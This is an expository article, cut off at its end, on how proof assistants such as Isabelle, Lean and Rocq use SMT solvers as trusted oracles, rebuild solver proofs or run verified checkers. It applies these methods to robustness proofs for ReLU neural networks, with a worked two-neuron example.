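# SMT solvers as trusted oracles in proof assistants for verifying neural network robustness

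## Proof assistants, solvers and the robustness question

A proof assistant is a program in which a person builds a formal proof and a small core checks every step. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula, such as one about real numbers, has a solution. Proof assistants suit long arguments with many definitions, where a person supplies the ideas, while solvers suit large amounts of arithmetic. When a proof needs such arithmetic, the user can send the question to a solver and treat it as a trusted oracle, meaning that the proof assistant records the solver's answer as a theorem without checking any proof of it.

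From about 2019, researchers applied this arrangement to neural networks. They most often wanted to prove robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the label the network gives it. Such a claim involves every weight in the network and infinitely many inputs, so it is poorly suited to a proof that a person writes step by step. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that the format of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has about 3,500 operators, and that a trained network may have millions of parameters. The earlier attempts they list to verify a trained network inside a proof assistant supported three operators, and all these attempts had trouble with scale.

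### The proof assistant and its kernel

Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Agda are proof assistants, also called interactive theorem provers or provers. In most provers, a small part called the kernel alone determines whether a proof is accepted. This design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a prover of the 1970s. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) describes the idea behind it, which came from the computer scientist Robin Milner. He gave theorems their own data type, thm, and made the inference rules of the logic the only operations that produce a value of this type. Other code can store, print and rearrange formulas, but it needs these rules to turn a formula into a theorem. *Computational Logic* (2017) gives the rule for "and" as an example. Given theorems φ and ψ, a kernel function named CONJ produces the theorem "φ and ψ", which carries the assumptions of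 both.

Everything else can stay outside the kernel, including tactics, the programs that search for proofs. Tactics may be long and contain mistakes. A faulty tactic may fail to prove the intended theorem, but it cannot create a false one. Neither can an external solver, provided that the prover rebuilds the solver's reasoning through the kernel. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) explains this for Isabelle, whose kernel rejects any step it cannot reproduce, and adds that no known kernel bug had affected a user's proof in the preceding 20 years.

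The trusted base of a theorem is everything that must be correct for the accepted theorem to be true. For an ordinary proof in a prover of this kind, that is the kernel together with the compiler and the machine underneath it. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) puts the kernel of HOL Light, one of the provers descended from LCF, at several hundred lines of code, which a person can read in full. (The survey also lists provers without a kernel, such as PVS and ACL2, where the trusted base is larger from the start.)

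Accepting a solver's answer without a proof adds the solver to the trusted base, along with any program that translated the question. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a mature solver for neural networks as a complex library that runs on several platforms and whose correctness is close to infeasible to prove directly.

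### What an SMT solver does

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT formula combines simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", and a theory fixes what the simple statements mean. In linear real arithmetic, the theory that matters most for neural networks, the simple statements are inequalities such as x + 3y ≤ 10, whose variables can be multiplied by constants and added, but not multiplied by each other. A formula is satisfiable (sat) if some assignment of numbers to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable (unsat) otherwise.

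Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the basic SMT algorithm. The solver first replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable and looks for a combination of truth values that satisfies the formula. A second procedure then checks the arithmetic to see whether the corresponding inequalities can all hold at once. For example, "x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10" becomes "p and q", which is satisfied when both variables are true. The arithmetic procedure finds that no number is both at most 0 and at least 10, so the solver excludes that combination and searches again. No other combination satisfies "p and q", so the solver returns unsat.

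A solver therefore determines whether something exists, whereas most theorems are about all cases. Users can check such a theorem with a solver because a formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment, exactly when its negation is unsat. To prove that every x with property P also has property Q, the user asks the solver for an x that has P but lacks Q. If the answer is unsat, no such x exists and the claim holds. If the answer is sat, the solver returns such an x, called a counterexample. Albarghouthi gives the example of the function f(x) = x and the claim that f(x) ≥ 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1, which is false because x = 0.99 is a counterexample.

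A solver's sat answer is easier to confirm than its unsat answer. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, point out that a counterexample needs no trust in the solver, because running the network on it shows whether the error is real. An unsat answer, which a robustness theorem depends on, typically can't be checked this way. Some tools can also give up. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) models a verifier as a function with three possible results: robustness proved, counterexample found and inconclusive. An inconclusive result takes time but produces no theorem, so it can't lead to a false one.

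### Robustness as a formula

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, without loops. Each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The last layer usually has no activation function. In a classifier, this layer produces one score per label, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest score.

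ReLU is not linear, but it is linear on each side of zero, and this is enough for an exact description in linear real arithmetic. If r is the output of the neuron and z its input, the formula is:

(if z > 0 then r = z) and (if z ≤ 0 then r = 0)

The formula for the whole network is the conjunction of such formulas for all neurons and one linear equation for each weighted sum. Its solutions are exactly the network's input–output pairs, and its length grows linearly with the number of neurons and connections.

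Albarghouthi notes that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so a full proof of correctness is impossible for such a task. Robustness is a weaker property that makes sense for almost any classifier. For example, if a network labels an image as a cat, slightly changing the brightness of the pixels should not change the label.

Local robustness makes this precise. Fix a network N, an input x₀ and a distance ε. The maximum norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest difference between x and x₀ in any single coordinate. N is locally robust at x₀ for ε if:

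for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then N gives x the same label as x₀

The condition after "if" describes a box in which each coordinate may move by at most ε in either direction. For a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, which is a 28 by 28 grey image, the box consists of 784 intervals, one per pixel. The formula has a single universal quantifier ("for all x"), and *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same form to define local robustness for input regions of any shape. Negating the formula gives a search for one x that violates it, which is the kind of problem a solver handles.

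With several labels, the negated claim is that some rival label scores at least as high as the original. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) expresses this by adding a layer to the network that subtracts each rival's score from the original label's score. For ten digits there are nine rivals, and the network is robust if all nine differences stay positive over the whole box.

Definitions of robustness vary slightly between papers. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) requires the outputs to move by at most a second constant δ, and does not compare labels. The two definitions can give different results, because the outputs can change a lot without changing the label, and near a boundary between labels a tiny change can be enough to change it. Below, robustness means that the label stays the same.

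Local robustness is a claim only about the box around a single input x₀. It does not require the label at x₀ to be correct, so a network that reads a particular 7 as a 1 throughout the box is robust there. A proof for one image does not carry over to the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) computes the robustness radius, the largest ε for which the claim holds, separately for each of 1,000 MNIST test images. The standard method narrows down each radius by trying one ε after another, with a new query for each trial. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) puts global robustness, which concerns any input, in a different class of properties.

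### A network small enough to check by hand

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues explain their method on a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

z1 = 2·x1 + x2

z2 = x2 − x1

y = 2·ReLU(z2) − ReLU(z1)

The question is whether y can lie between 4 and 5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The same network becomes a classifier if we label an input A when y is below 1.5 and B otherwise. At the centre (0.5, 0.5), z1 is 1.5 and z2 is 0, so y is −1.5 and the label is A.

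For ε = 0.5, the box around the centre is the square [0,1]². To show that this label is stable, we need to prove the theorem that y < 1.5 at every point of the square. The solver's query consists of the bounds 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, the three equations above, and the negated conclusion y ≥ 1.5. If the solver returns unsat, the network is robust on the square.

Bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, finds guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. From the bounds on the inputs, z1 lies between 0 and 3, and z2 lies between −1 and 1. So ReLU(z1) lies between 0 and 3, and ReLU(z2) between 0 and 1. The largest y compatible with these limits is 2·1 − 0 = 2. That would be enough to answer the original question, since 2 is below 4, but not this one, since 2 is above 1.5. The limit is too high because bound propagation treats the two ReLUs as independent.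 On the square, z2 reaches 1 only at (0, 1) and z1 drops to 0 only at (0, 0), so no single input achieves both.

A case split recovers the precision that the bounds lost. It divides the query in two, according to whether a particular ReLU is active or inactive. Here only ReLU(z2) needs a split, because z2 can have either sign. ReLU(z1) equals z1 because z1 is never negative on the square.

- If z2 ≤ 0, then ReLU(z2) = 0 and y = −z1. Since z1 is at least 0, y ≤ 0.
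- If z2 ≥ 0, then ReLU(z2) = z2 and y = 2·(x2 − x1) − (2·x1 + x2) = x2 − 4·x1. This is largest when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, so y ≤ 1.

Neither case allows y ≥ 1.5, so the query is unsat and the network is robust on [0,1]². The upper bound of 1 is exact because y = 1 at (0, 1). The robustness radius at the centre is a little larger than 0.5. At ε = 0.6, the box contains the point (−0.1, 1.1), where y is exactly 1.5 and the label changes to B.

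Neural network verifiers are solvers specialised for such questions, and they automate the same steps. Marabou is the most important one for this subject. It first ignores the ReLUs and gives the linear part of the query to a linear solver. If that part has no solution, the answer is unsat. If it has a solution that also respects the ReLUs, the answer is sat. Otherwise Marabou splits on a ReLU and repeats the process for each case. The splits form a tree, and the original query is unsat when every branch ends in a contradiction between linear constraints. A solver can also record each contradiction as a list of multipliers for another program to check.

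The difficulty is the size of the tree, which may have up to 2ⁿ cases when the bounds leave the signs of n ReLUs open. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with only ReLUs and properties that only set limits on inputs and outputs, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Small networks are manageable. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies Marabou to networks with one layer of 10 neurons, which have at most 1,024 cases, and reports that the result is always conclusive at this size. For larger networks, feasibility depends on how many splits the verifier can avoid by tightening the bounds and choosing well which ReLU to split next. An oracle theorem relies on the intricate code that does this.

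### The three conditions

Suppose that a prover accepts the unsat answer for the example and records the theorem that every input in [0,1]² receives label A. The kernel will check every later step that uses this theorem. It has no means of checking the theorem itself. Whether the theorem holds for a real system depends on three conditions:

1. The formula sent to the solver means the same as the theorem in the prover.
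2. The solver's answer is right.
3. The network described in the formula is the network that runs.

The conditions correspond to problems that Cordeiro and colleagues identify across neural network verification, whether or not a proof assistant is involved.

The formula can contain ordinary mistakes. VNN-LIB, the usual query language for neural network verifiers, supports only satisfiability questions, so whoever writes the query must negate the claim by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness claim that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. In the small example, someone might swap two numbers and write 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0. No input satisfies this, so the query is unsat whatever the network does. The solver's answer is correct, but it doesn't support the theorem. Errors can also come from units, because programs often rescale their data before a network receives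 it. A theorem about a temperature change of 50 degrees may correspond to ε = 0.5 in the query. Someone who writes 0.05 instead has proved a much weaker statement, and the mistake isn't visible in the query.

Isac and colleagues observe that verification tools are as prone to errors as any other program. Many also manipulate large systems of equations in floating-point arithmetic, where small rounding errors can build up. A logical error can do as much harm. If a verifier skipped the case z2 ≥ 0 in the example, it would find y ≤ 0 everywhere and report robustness for a threshold of 0.5 as well, although y is 1 at (0, 1). A proof of the unsat answer that the proof assistant could check would remove the need to trust the solver here. It would not detect swapped bounds in the query or a difference between the network and the one in the formula.

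The formula often differs from the deployed network, because the formula usually describes a network over the real numbers and the deployed network computes in floating point. *No Soundness in the Real World* treats the two as separate objects for this reason. The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions, and according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the standard file format for exchanging networks does not record that order. Retraining the network after the proof can create a much larger mismatch than rounding does, because the theorem remains true of the old network but the system no longer runs it. If retraining changes the weight on ReLU(z2) in the example network from 2 to 3, the output at (0, 1) becomes 3 − 1 = 2 and the label there is B.

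## How proof assistants came to accept solver answers

Since the 1990s, developers have connected proof assistants to solvers in four ways, which differ in how much of the solver's work the kernel repeats. The proof assistant can accept the solver's answer as a theorem, use it as a hint about which lemmas matter, rebuild the solver's proof through the kernel, or run a certificate checker proved correct inside the proof assistant.

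A small goal from the example network helps to compare them. When ReLU(z2) is active, the output of that network is x2 − 4·x1. Suppose we want the following theorem, which we can call G:

if x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 1, then x2 − 4·x1 < 2

The solver receives the negation of G, which consists of the inequalities x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 1 and x2 − 4·x1 ≥ 2. The first two imply that x2 − 4·x1 is at most 1, so the three have no common solution and the solver returns unsat.

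### Accepting the answer as a theorem

PVS, a prover that SRI International released in the early 1990s, has built-in decision procedures for arithmetic and equality and no LCF-style kernel. It closes a goal when these procedures report that the goal holds. Blanchette, Böhme and Paulson write in *Extending Sledgehammer with SMT Solvers* that PVS also uses the SMT solver Yices as an oracle.

Provers with a kernel needed an explicit exception to accept a theorem from an outside program, called an oracle. By the late 1990s, HOL and Isabelle both allowed this, as long as the prover recorded where the theorem came from. In HOL4, the current version of HOL, every theorem carries a tag naming the oracles it depends on, and each inference rule copies the tags of its premises to its conclusion. The user can therefore check the tag on a finished theorem to see whether any step of its proof relied on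 an oracle. Isabelle also tracks its oracles.

The exception amounts to one extra inference rule. Let φ be the goal and T the program that translates the prover's formulas into the solver's language. The rule is:

from solver(T(¬φ)) = unsat, conclude ⊢ φ (with the solver's name as a tag)

The sign ⊢ means φ is now a theorem. For the goal G, the kernel receives the statement of G and the tag, and does no arithmetic. If the solver had returned unsat for the negation of "x2 − 4·x1 < −7", the kernel would have accepted that inequality as a theorem too.

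The rule is sound if it never produces a theorem that is false in the prover's logic. Two properties together guarantee this:

- If ¬φ is satisfiable in the prover's logic, then T(¬φ) is satisfiable in the solver's logic.
- If the solver returns unsat for a formula, that formula has no solution.

To see why, suppose that φ can fail. Then ¬φ is satisfiable, so T(¬φ) is satisfiable, and a correct solver can't return unsat for it.

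The requirement on the translation applies in only one direction, so the translation may lose information. When a goal contains a term that the solver doesn't support, Böhme and Weber (2010), in *Integration of SMT Solvers with ITPs*, replace the term with a fresh uninterpreted symbol. The new formula can have more solutions than the old one but never fewer, so at worst the solver fails to prove a true goal. For some functions, such as max, they add the definition to the query instead.

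A translation that removes solutions is dangerous because it can lead the prover to accept a false theorem. Böhme and Weber warn of subtle differences between functions in the prover and their supposed counterparts in the solver. For example, Isabelle and Lean both define 3 − 5 as 0 on natural numbers. If a careless translation turned this operation into ordinary integer subtraction, the solver would correctly report that (x − y) + y = x always holds, and the prover would record this as a theorem about natural numbers. But in the prover (3 − 5) + 5 is 5, so the theorem is false. Malformed input is another risk. Böhme and Weber quote the Yices warning that the solver does no checking and "can behave unpredictably if given bad input", so the translation must ensure that the input is correct.

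A single false theorem is enough to make the whole theory inconsistent. The faulty verifier described earlier reports that the example network's output stays below 0.5 on the whole square, and the oracle rule turns this report into a theorem. The user can apply the theorem to the point (0, 1), where the kernel can calculate that the output is 1. This gives 1 < 0.5, which the kernel can refute, so the theory contains a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1 and the robustness of every other network.

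The same thing can happen with any wrong unsat answer in linear real arithmetic. If such a query with rational coefficients has a solution, it also has a rational one, which the kernel can check by calculation. However, this affects only tagged theorems, because the kernel has checked a complete proof of every untagged theorem, whatever else the user has accepted.

### Using the answer as advice

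Sledgehammer, available in Isabelle since 2007, uses external provers without trusting them. Given a goal, it picks a few hundred lemmas from Isabelle's libraries that share symbols with the goal, translates the goal and the lemmas, and runs several external provers on them in parallel. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer passes the lemmas used in that proof to metis, a prover inside Isabelle whose steps all go through the kernel. Metis then finds its own proof, usually quickly because it has few lemmas to consider. Blanchette and colleagues conclude that the external provers essentially serve as "very precise relevance filters".

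Errors in the translation do little harm in this arrangement. For a long time, Sledgehammer's translation for first-order provers omitted some type information, and about 5% of the proofs these provers found were invalid in Isabelle's logic. Metis could not reproduce the invalid proofs, so the user lost some time but did not get a false theorem.

Blanchette and colleagues added SMT solvers to Sledgehammer in late 2010. Isabelle already had an smt command, but users had to select the lemmas themselves and guess whether a solver would help. The researchers counted 7,958 calls to Isabelle's simplifier and none to smt in the Isabelle proofs accepted in 2010 and early 2011 by the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection. Once Sledgehammer made these choices automatically, the solvers raised the success rate from 54.2% to 60.1% on goals from ten Isabelle theories, and from 39.2% to 44.7% on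 the goals that Isabelle's standard tactics couldn't solve immediately.

Arithmetic contributed surprisingly little to this. Only 13.2% of the successful Z3 proofs involved an arithmetic procedure, and metis, which has no arithmetic procedures, could redo 78.8% of Z3's proofs from the lemmas alone. Questions about neural networks depend mainly on arithmetic. The goal G needs no library lemmas, since its three inequalities contain all the relevant information and the work is in combining them. A list of lemmas doesn't help with that, so the prover also needs the solver's arithmetic.

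### Rebuilding the solver's proof

Some solvers can output a proof with their unsat answer. In proof replay, the proof assistant repeats every step of this proof through its kernel. Hurlin, Chaieb and colleagues did this with Isabelle and the SMT prover haRVey in *Practical Proof Reconstruction for First-order Logic and Set-Theoretical Constructions* (2007). Böhme applied the idea to Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver, in *Proof Reconstruction for Z3 in Isabelle/HOL*, because solvers keep growing more complex as developers add features and theories, which gives grounds to doubt their soundness.

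For the goal G, the kernel now receives an argument:

1. Assume that G is false. Then x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 1 and x2 − 4·x1 ≥ 2 for some x1 and x2.
2. Multiply x1 ≥ 0 by −4, which gives −4·x1 ≤ 0.
3. Add x2 ≤ 1, which gives x2 − 4·x1 ≤ 1.
4. Combine this with x2 − 4·x1 ≥ 2, which gives 2 ≤ 1, a contradiction.
5. Conclude G.

The result is an ordinary theorem without a tag. Neither the solver nor the translation belongs to its trusted base, because the argument ends in the prover's own statement of G. Suppose the translation had swapped two bounds and sent 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0 to the solver. The solver's proof would then start from an assumption that the prover doesn't have, and the replay would fail. (If the user had swapped the bounds in the theorem itself, the replay would succeed and the theorem would be worthless.)

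Real proofs are often less detailed than this one. Z3's proof format had 34 rules in 2010, and Böhme and Weber (2010), in *Fast LCF-Style Proof Reconstruction for Z3*, wrote a replay method for each in Isabelle and HOL4. Most of the rules cover simple logical steps, but one only states that a set of arithmetic facts is inconsistent, for example 0 < x − 3y and x − 3y < 0. With such a rule, steps 2 to 4 above become a single line that omits the factor −4, so the proof assistant has to find it again.

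Böhme and Weber's first prototype called Isabelle's general proof tools for each step. These tools performed badly because Z3's steps contain huge formulas but need only shallow reasoning. Avoiding the tools made the replay up to a thousand times faster. The researchers also proved more than 200 general theorems in advance, and 76% of Z3's simplification steps were instances of these. The program stores theorems it has derived so that it can reuse them. Half of the remaining time went into 15% of the steps, mainly those that required a search for arithmetic arguments.

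Isabelle replayed 962 of 1,273 Z3 proofs from a standard collection of SMT problems. Another 19% ran out of time. The results differ widely between kinds of problem:

| Kind of problem | Z3 proofs | Replayed | Median solving time | Median replay time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integer arithmetic with arrays and quantifiers | 187 | 187 | 0.03 s | 0.06 s |
| Real arithmetic with unspecified functions | 100 | 100 | 0.06 s | 3.35 s |
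| Real arithmetic alone | 88 | 55 | 0.15 s | 23.87 s |
| Integer arithmetic alone | 100 | 26 | 3.74 s | 45.27 s |

The arithmetic is linear in all four rows. In the third row, which is the closest to a network query, the median replay took about 160 times as long as the median solver run. The true gap is larger because the replay times leave out the proofs that timed out.

Replay can still be much faster than doing without a solver. Blanchette and colleagues give the example of a sequence in which each number is calculated by taking the absolute value of the previous number and subtracting the one before that. The sequence repeats after nine steps for any two starting integers. This statement resembles a network query because it contains nine absolute values, and an absolute value, like a ReLU, is linear on each side of zero. SMT solvers prove it almost instantly and the replay takes a few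 seconds, while Isabelle's own arithmetic procedure needs several minutes.

Later work moved to more detailed proofs. The solver veriT produces them in a format named Alethe, and for years Isabelle could replay proofs only from Z3 and veriT. In *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues (2025) added support for cvc5, a newer and more powerful solver. They extended cvc5 to output Alethe, hoping that Isabelle's existing replay code would work unchanged. They chose Alethe over Z3's format because the latter has coarse steps, thin documentation, and known bugs that the developers don't plan to fix soon.

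Isabelle's code supported only part of the Alethe standard, which has 103 rules, and its active developers did not know exactly which part. In some places the code relied on veriT behavior that the standard doesn't mention. Some of cvc5's steps also had no counterpart in Alethe. For example, cvc5 has a rule for multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number, as step 2 above requires (up to the sign). Expressing this in the old Alethe rules would have taken many extra steps, including a computationally intensive arithmetic one, so Lachnitt and colleagues added new rules to the standard. They tested the result on SMT problems that come from Isabelle and on existing Isabelle proofs, and report that cvc5 complements the other solvers in Sledgehammer. Isabelle can now also check proofs for SMT problems from outside Isabelle.

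An Alethe proof may still contain holes, which are steps the solver states without usable detail. One kind covers steps that match no rule. Another covers any valid combination of integer inequalities, which can take a lot of work to confirm.

Lean had no comparable connection until Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Lean-SMT*, built one for cvc5. Lean-SMT first simplifies the goal with steps that the kernel can check, then translates it and asks cvc5 for a proof. It turns the steps of that proof into Lean in three ways:

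- For 163 of cvc5's rules there is a matching Lean theorem, and the step becomes an instance of it.
- For 37 rules a small program assembles the argument. An example is the addition of several inequalities, as in step 3 above, where the program has to pick the right theorem for each combination of <, ≤ and =.
- For 5 rules Lean runs a verified procedure. One such procedure expands two polynomials and compares the results, and its correctness proof takes 620 lines.

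These are about 30% of cvc5's rules, which number more than 660. If Lean-SMT can't translate a step, it leaves that step to the user as a separate goal.

Replay also catches an error that translation from Lean can introduce. SMT solvers assume that every type has at least one element, but a type in Lean may be empty. A solver can therefore "prove" that an element exists where there may be none. Lean-SMT rejects a step that depends on this assumption unless Lean can show that the type isn't empty, a check that would be missing if the solver were a trusted oracle.

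Mohamed and colleagues tested Lean-SMT on 5,000 problems that Sledgehammer had generated from Isabelle. The solver cvc5 found proofs for 2,868 of them, and Lean-SMT checked all but two, although 19 of the checked proofs contained holes. Checking took less than a second for 98% of the problems and less than five seconds for the rest. Sledgehammer with veriT solved 2,211 of the same problems and replayed 2,180 proofs. Replay is now fast for problems like these, which come from ordinary formal mathematics and program verification. On the general SMT problems used in solver competitions, Lean-SMT checked only 71% of cvc5's proofs.

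### Running a verified checker

SMTCoq connects SMT solvers to Rocq without rebuilding their proofs step by step. Its central part is a program, written in Rocq's own language, that takes a formula F and a certificate c and returns true or false. SMTCoq's developers proved a theorem about this program in Rocq:

for all F and c: if check(F, c) = true, then F is unsat

The kernel checked this theorem once. To prove G, SMTCoq applies it to the negation of G and the certificate from the solver. The kernel then only has to confirm that check(F, c) evaluates to true, which it does by running the program. The program does the multiplication by −4 and the addition as ordinary calculations, so the kernel doesn't build a separate theorem for "x2 − 4·x1 ≤ 1". As with replay, the result carries no tag, and the solver is outside the trusted base.

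This saves time only if the prover can run programs quickly. Mohamed and colleagues explain that Rocq runs them very quickly and Lean does not, which was one reason they chose replay. Lean can compile a checking procedure to machine code, and they measured speedups of up to 25 times on very large expressions. The user then has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

A verified checker is also harder to maintain. Any change in the certificate format means that someone has to prove the correctness theorem again, while a replay tool needs a change only in the method for the affected rule. SMTCoq works with proofs from veriT versions up to 2016. The comparison that Mohamed and colleagues ran on 11,804 competition problems without quantifiers, the class to which network queries belong, shows the effect:

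| Solver and checker | Proofs from the solver | Checked | Checked without holes | Trusted, besides the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 | Rocq's kernel and its translation to OCaml |
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 9,263 | 5,091 | 4,869 | Lean's kernel |
| cvc5 and Ethos | 9,203 | 8,860 | 6,892 | Ethos and its description of cvc5's rules |

SMTCoq checked every proof it received and was fast, but its old solver produced fewer than half as many proofs as cvc5. Lean-SMT covered more problems in total, yet it left 45% of cvc5's proofs unchecked within the limit of 20 minutes for solving and checking together. Ethos is a conventional checker in C++ that nobody has verified. It checked the most proofs and was generally faster than Lean-SMT. (In this test SMTCoq ran outside Rocq, as an OCaml program that Rocq had generated from the verified code. This is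 why the table lists the translation to OCaml.)

Industry has begun to ask for verified checkers too. Siemens Mobility uses Z3 to verify railway interlockings, the systems that prevent signals and points from sending trains onto conflicting routes. Z3, like any solver, can return a wrong answer. *Verifying Z3 RUP Proofs with Coq/Rocq and Agda* (Setzer, 2025) presents a checker for Z3's proofs that Setzer's group at Swansea developed with Siemens. The company requires Z3 because it is an industrial tool from Microsoft, and partly because of liability, so the group could not switch to a solver with a more convenient proof format.

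Z3's older proofs spelled out every inference, which made them easy to check but too large. Since 2022, Z3 has offered a compressed format whose steps follow a rule called reverse unit propagation (RUP). Each step adds a statement, which the checker confirms by assuming the opposite and drawing only the simplest conclusions until it reaches a contradiction. For example, suppose "p or q" and "p or not q" are already known, and the step adds p. The checker assumes "not p". The first statement then forces q and the second forces "not q", so p must hold.

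The group proved in both Agda and Rocq that every statement the checker accepts follows from the earlier ones. On railway examples, a proof with about 30,000 steps took 3 minutes to check and one with about 500,000 steps took 7.5 hours, so the time grew much faster than the number of steps. The checker covers only the propositional part of Z3's reasoning, which treats each inequality as a letter like p. G has hardly any propositional part. Its proof depends on the arithmetic fact that the three inequalities conflict, which the checker doesn't examine. Setzer also says that verified extraction of programs from Rocq is still needed.

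He adds a warning from his own experience. His toy interlocking system was fully verified, but its trains started to disappear. The theorem evidently didn't rule this out, and a better proof checker would not have helped.

### Why users still trust solvers

Now that proof replay and verified checkers are available, the remaining reasons to trust a solver as an oracle are speed and coverage. Speed matters most for large arithmetic problems. A query about a network may need thousands of case splits, each of which adds its own contradiction to the proof, and the figures above show that replay is slowest on arithmetic without quantifiers. A user who is still changing the theorem may not want to wait for replay after every edit.

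A prover can replay a solver's proof only if the solver produces one and the prover can read it. When Blanchette and colleagues extended Sledgehammer, Isabelle could replay proofs from Z3 but had to accept the SMT solvers Yices and CVC3 as oracles. Lean-SMT doesn't yet support bit-vectors, floating-point numbers or strings. Torstensson and Weber, in *Oracle Integration of Floating-Point Solvers with Isabelle*, let the user either accept a floating-point solver's answer as a theorem or have Isabelle attempt its own proof. A solver's proof generator may also be less reliable than the rest of the solver. Z3 often crashed in the first experiments with Sledgehammer because of a bug in its proof generator, which is off by default and had seen little testing.

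Many Isabelle users still reject the oracle. Blanchette and colleagues write that it is "generally frowned upon", since the user has to trust both the solver and the translation. Böhme and Weber's replay exposed several bugs in Z3, including one that affected soundness, and Blanchette and colleagues found soundness bugs in both Yices and Z3 during their evaluation. Replay is also less burdensome than it first appears, because Isabelle can store Z3's proof next to the theorem, so that later checks need no solver, and a user can work with the oracle during development and replay the proofs at the end.

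This reply is convincing when a proof exists and the replay finishes. Otherwise, a tagged theorem is often the only theorem users can get in practice. Smtlink, which connects the prover ACL2 to Z3, and Schmitty, a library that lets Agda call SMT solvers, both accept the solver's answer on trust. The first researchers who wanted robustness theorems from Marabou also had to trust its answers, because Marabou could not output proofs until Isac and colleagues added this ability in 2022.

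## Real arithmetic between the solver and the prover

Whether a solver can decide a formula over the real numbers depends on the operations in it. A ReLU network needs only addition and multiplication by constants, and solvers can in principle decide every formula of this kind. Products of variables make the problem much harder, though still decidable. Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations contain exponentials, and nobody knows a general decision procedure for formulas with these.

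### Linear arithmetic

SMT solvers usually handle linear arithmetic with the simplex method. For the goal G above, the query consists of x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 1 and x2 − 4·x1 ≥ 2, and the method runs as follows:

1. The solver introduces a variable s = x2 − 4·x1. Each inequality is now a bound on one variable: x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 1 and s ≥ 2.
2. It starts with all three variables at 0, which violates only s ≥ 2.
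3. It raises s to 2 by raising x2, and rewrites the equation as x2 = s + 4·x1. Now x2 is 2, which violates x2 ≤ 1.
4. To lower x2 it would have to lower s or x1, but both are already at their lower bounds. The solver returns unsat.

The last equation also provides the evidence, because a checker can use its coefficients, 1 and 4, as multipliers to combine the bounds. A list of such multipliers is called a contradiction vector.

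Z3's page *Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3* describes linear real arithmetic as solvable in polynomial time when the inequalities are joined only by "and". Adding "or" makes the problem NP-hard, and every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds an "or".

### Polynomial arithmetic

In the 1930s Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers. It uses quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement with an equivalent one that has fewer quantifiers. For example, "there is an x with x² + b·x + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. Once all quantifiers and variables are gone, the statement can be checked by calculating with numbers.

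Tarski's own procedure is far too slow to use. George Collins published a better one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, in 1975. It relies on the fact that a polynomial can change sign only at a root. Take the following goal, which we can call P:

if x ≤ 1, then 4 − 6x + 3x² − x³ ≥ 0

The only real root of this polynomial is 1, so its sign is the same for all x below 1. Testing x = 0, where the value is 4, and x = 1, where it is 0, proves P. With several variables, the procedure first computes polynomials in fewer variables whose roots mark where the number or order of the original polynomials' roots can change. It then divides the space into cells on which every polynomial has a constant sign. The number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so this method would be impractical for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

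Z3 avoids building all the cells. Its nlsat procedure, which Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura published in 2012, chooses values for the variables one at a time and uses the decomposition only to explain failures. Suppose the query is x² + y² < 1 and x·y > 1. If nlsat tries x = 1/2, the second inequality requires y > 2 and the first requires y < 1, so no y works. The same conflict occurs for every x between 0 and 1, so nlsat excludes the whole interval. A few more exclusions cover the rest of the line, which proves the query unsatisfiable. The worst case still takes a great deal of computation, but many queries need few cells.

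A prover that wants evidence for such an answer would have to follow the theory behind the cells, which is long. For many polynomial claims there is a simpler kind of evidence, a sum-of-squares certificate. For P it is this identity:

4 − 6x + 3x² − x³ = (1 − x)·((x − 1)² + 3)

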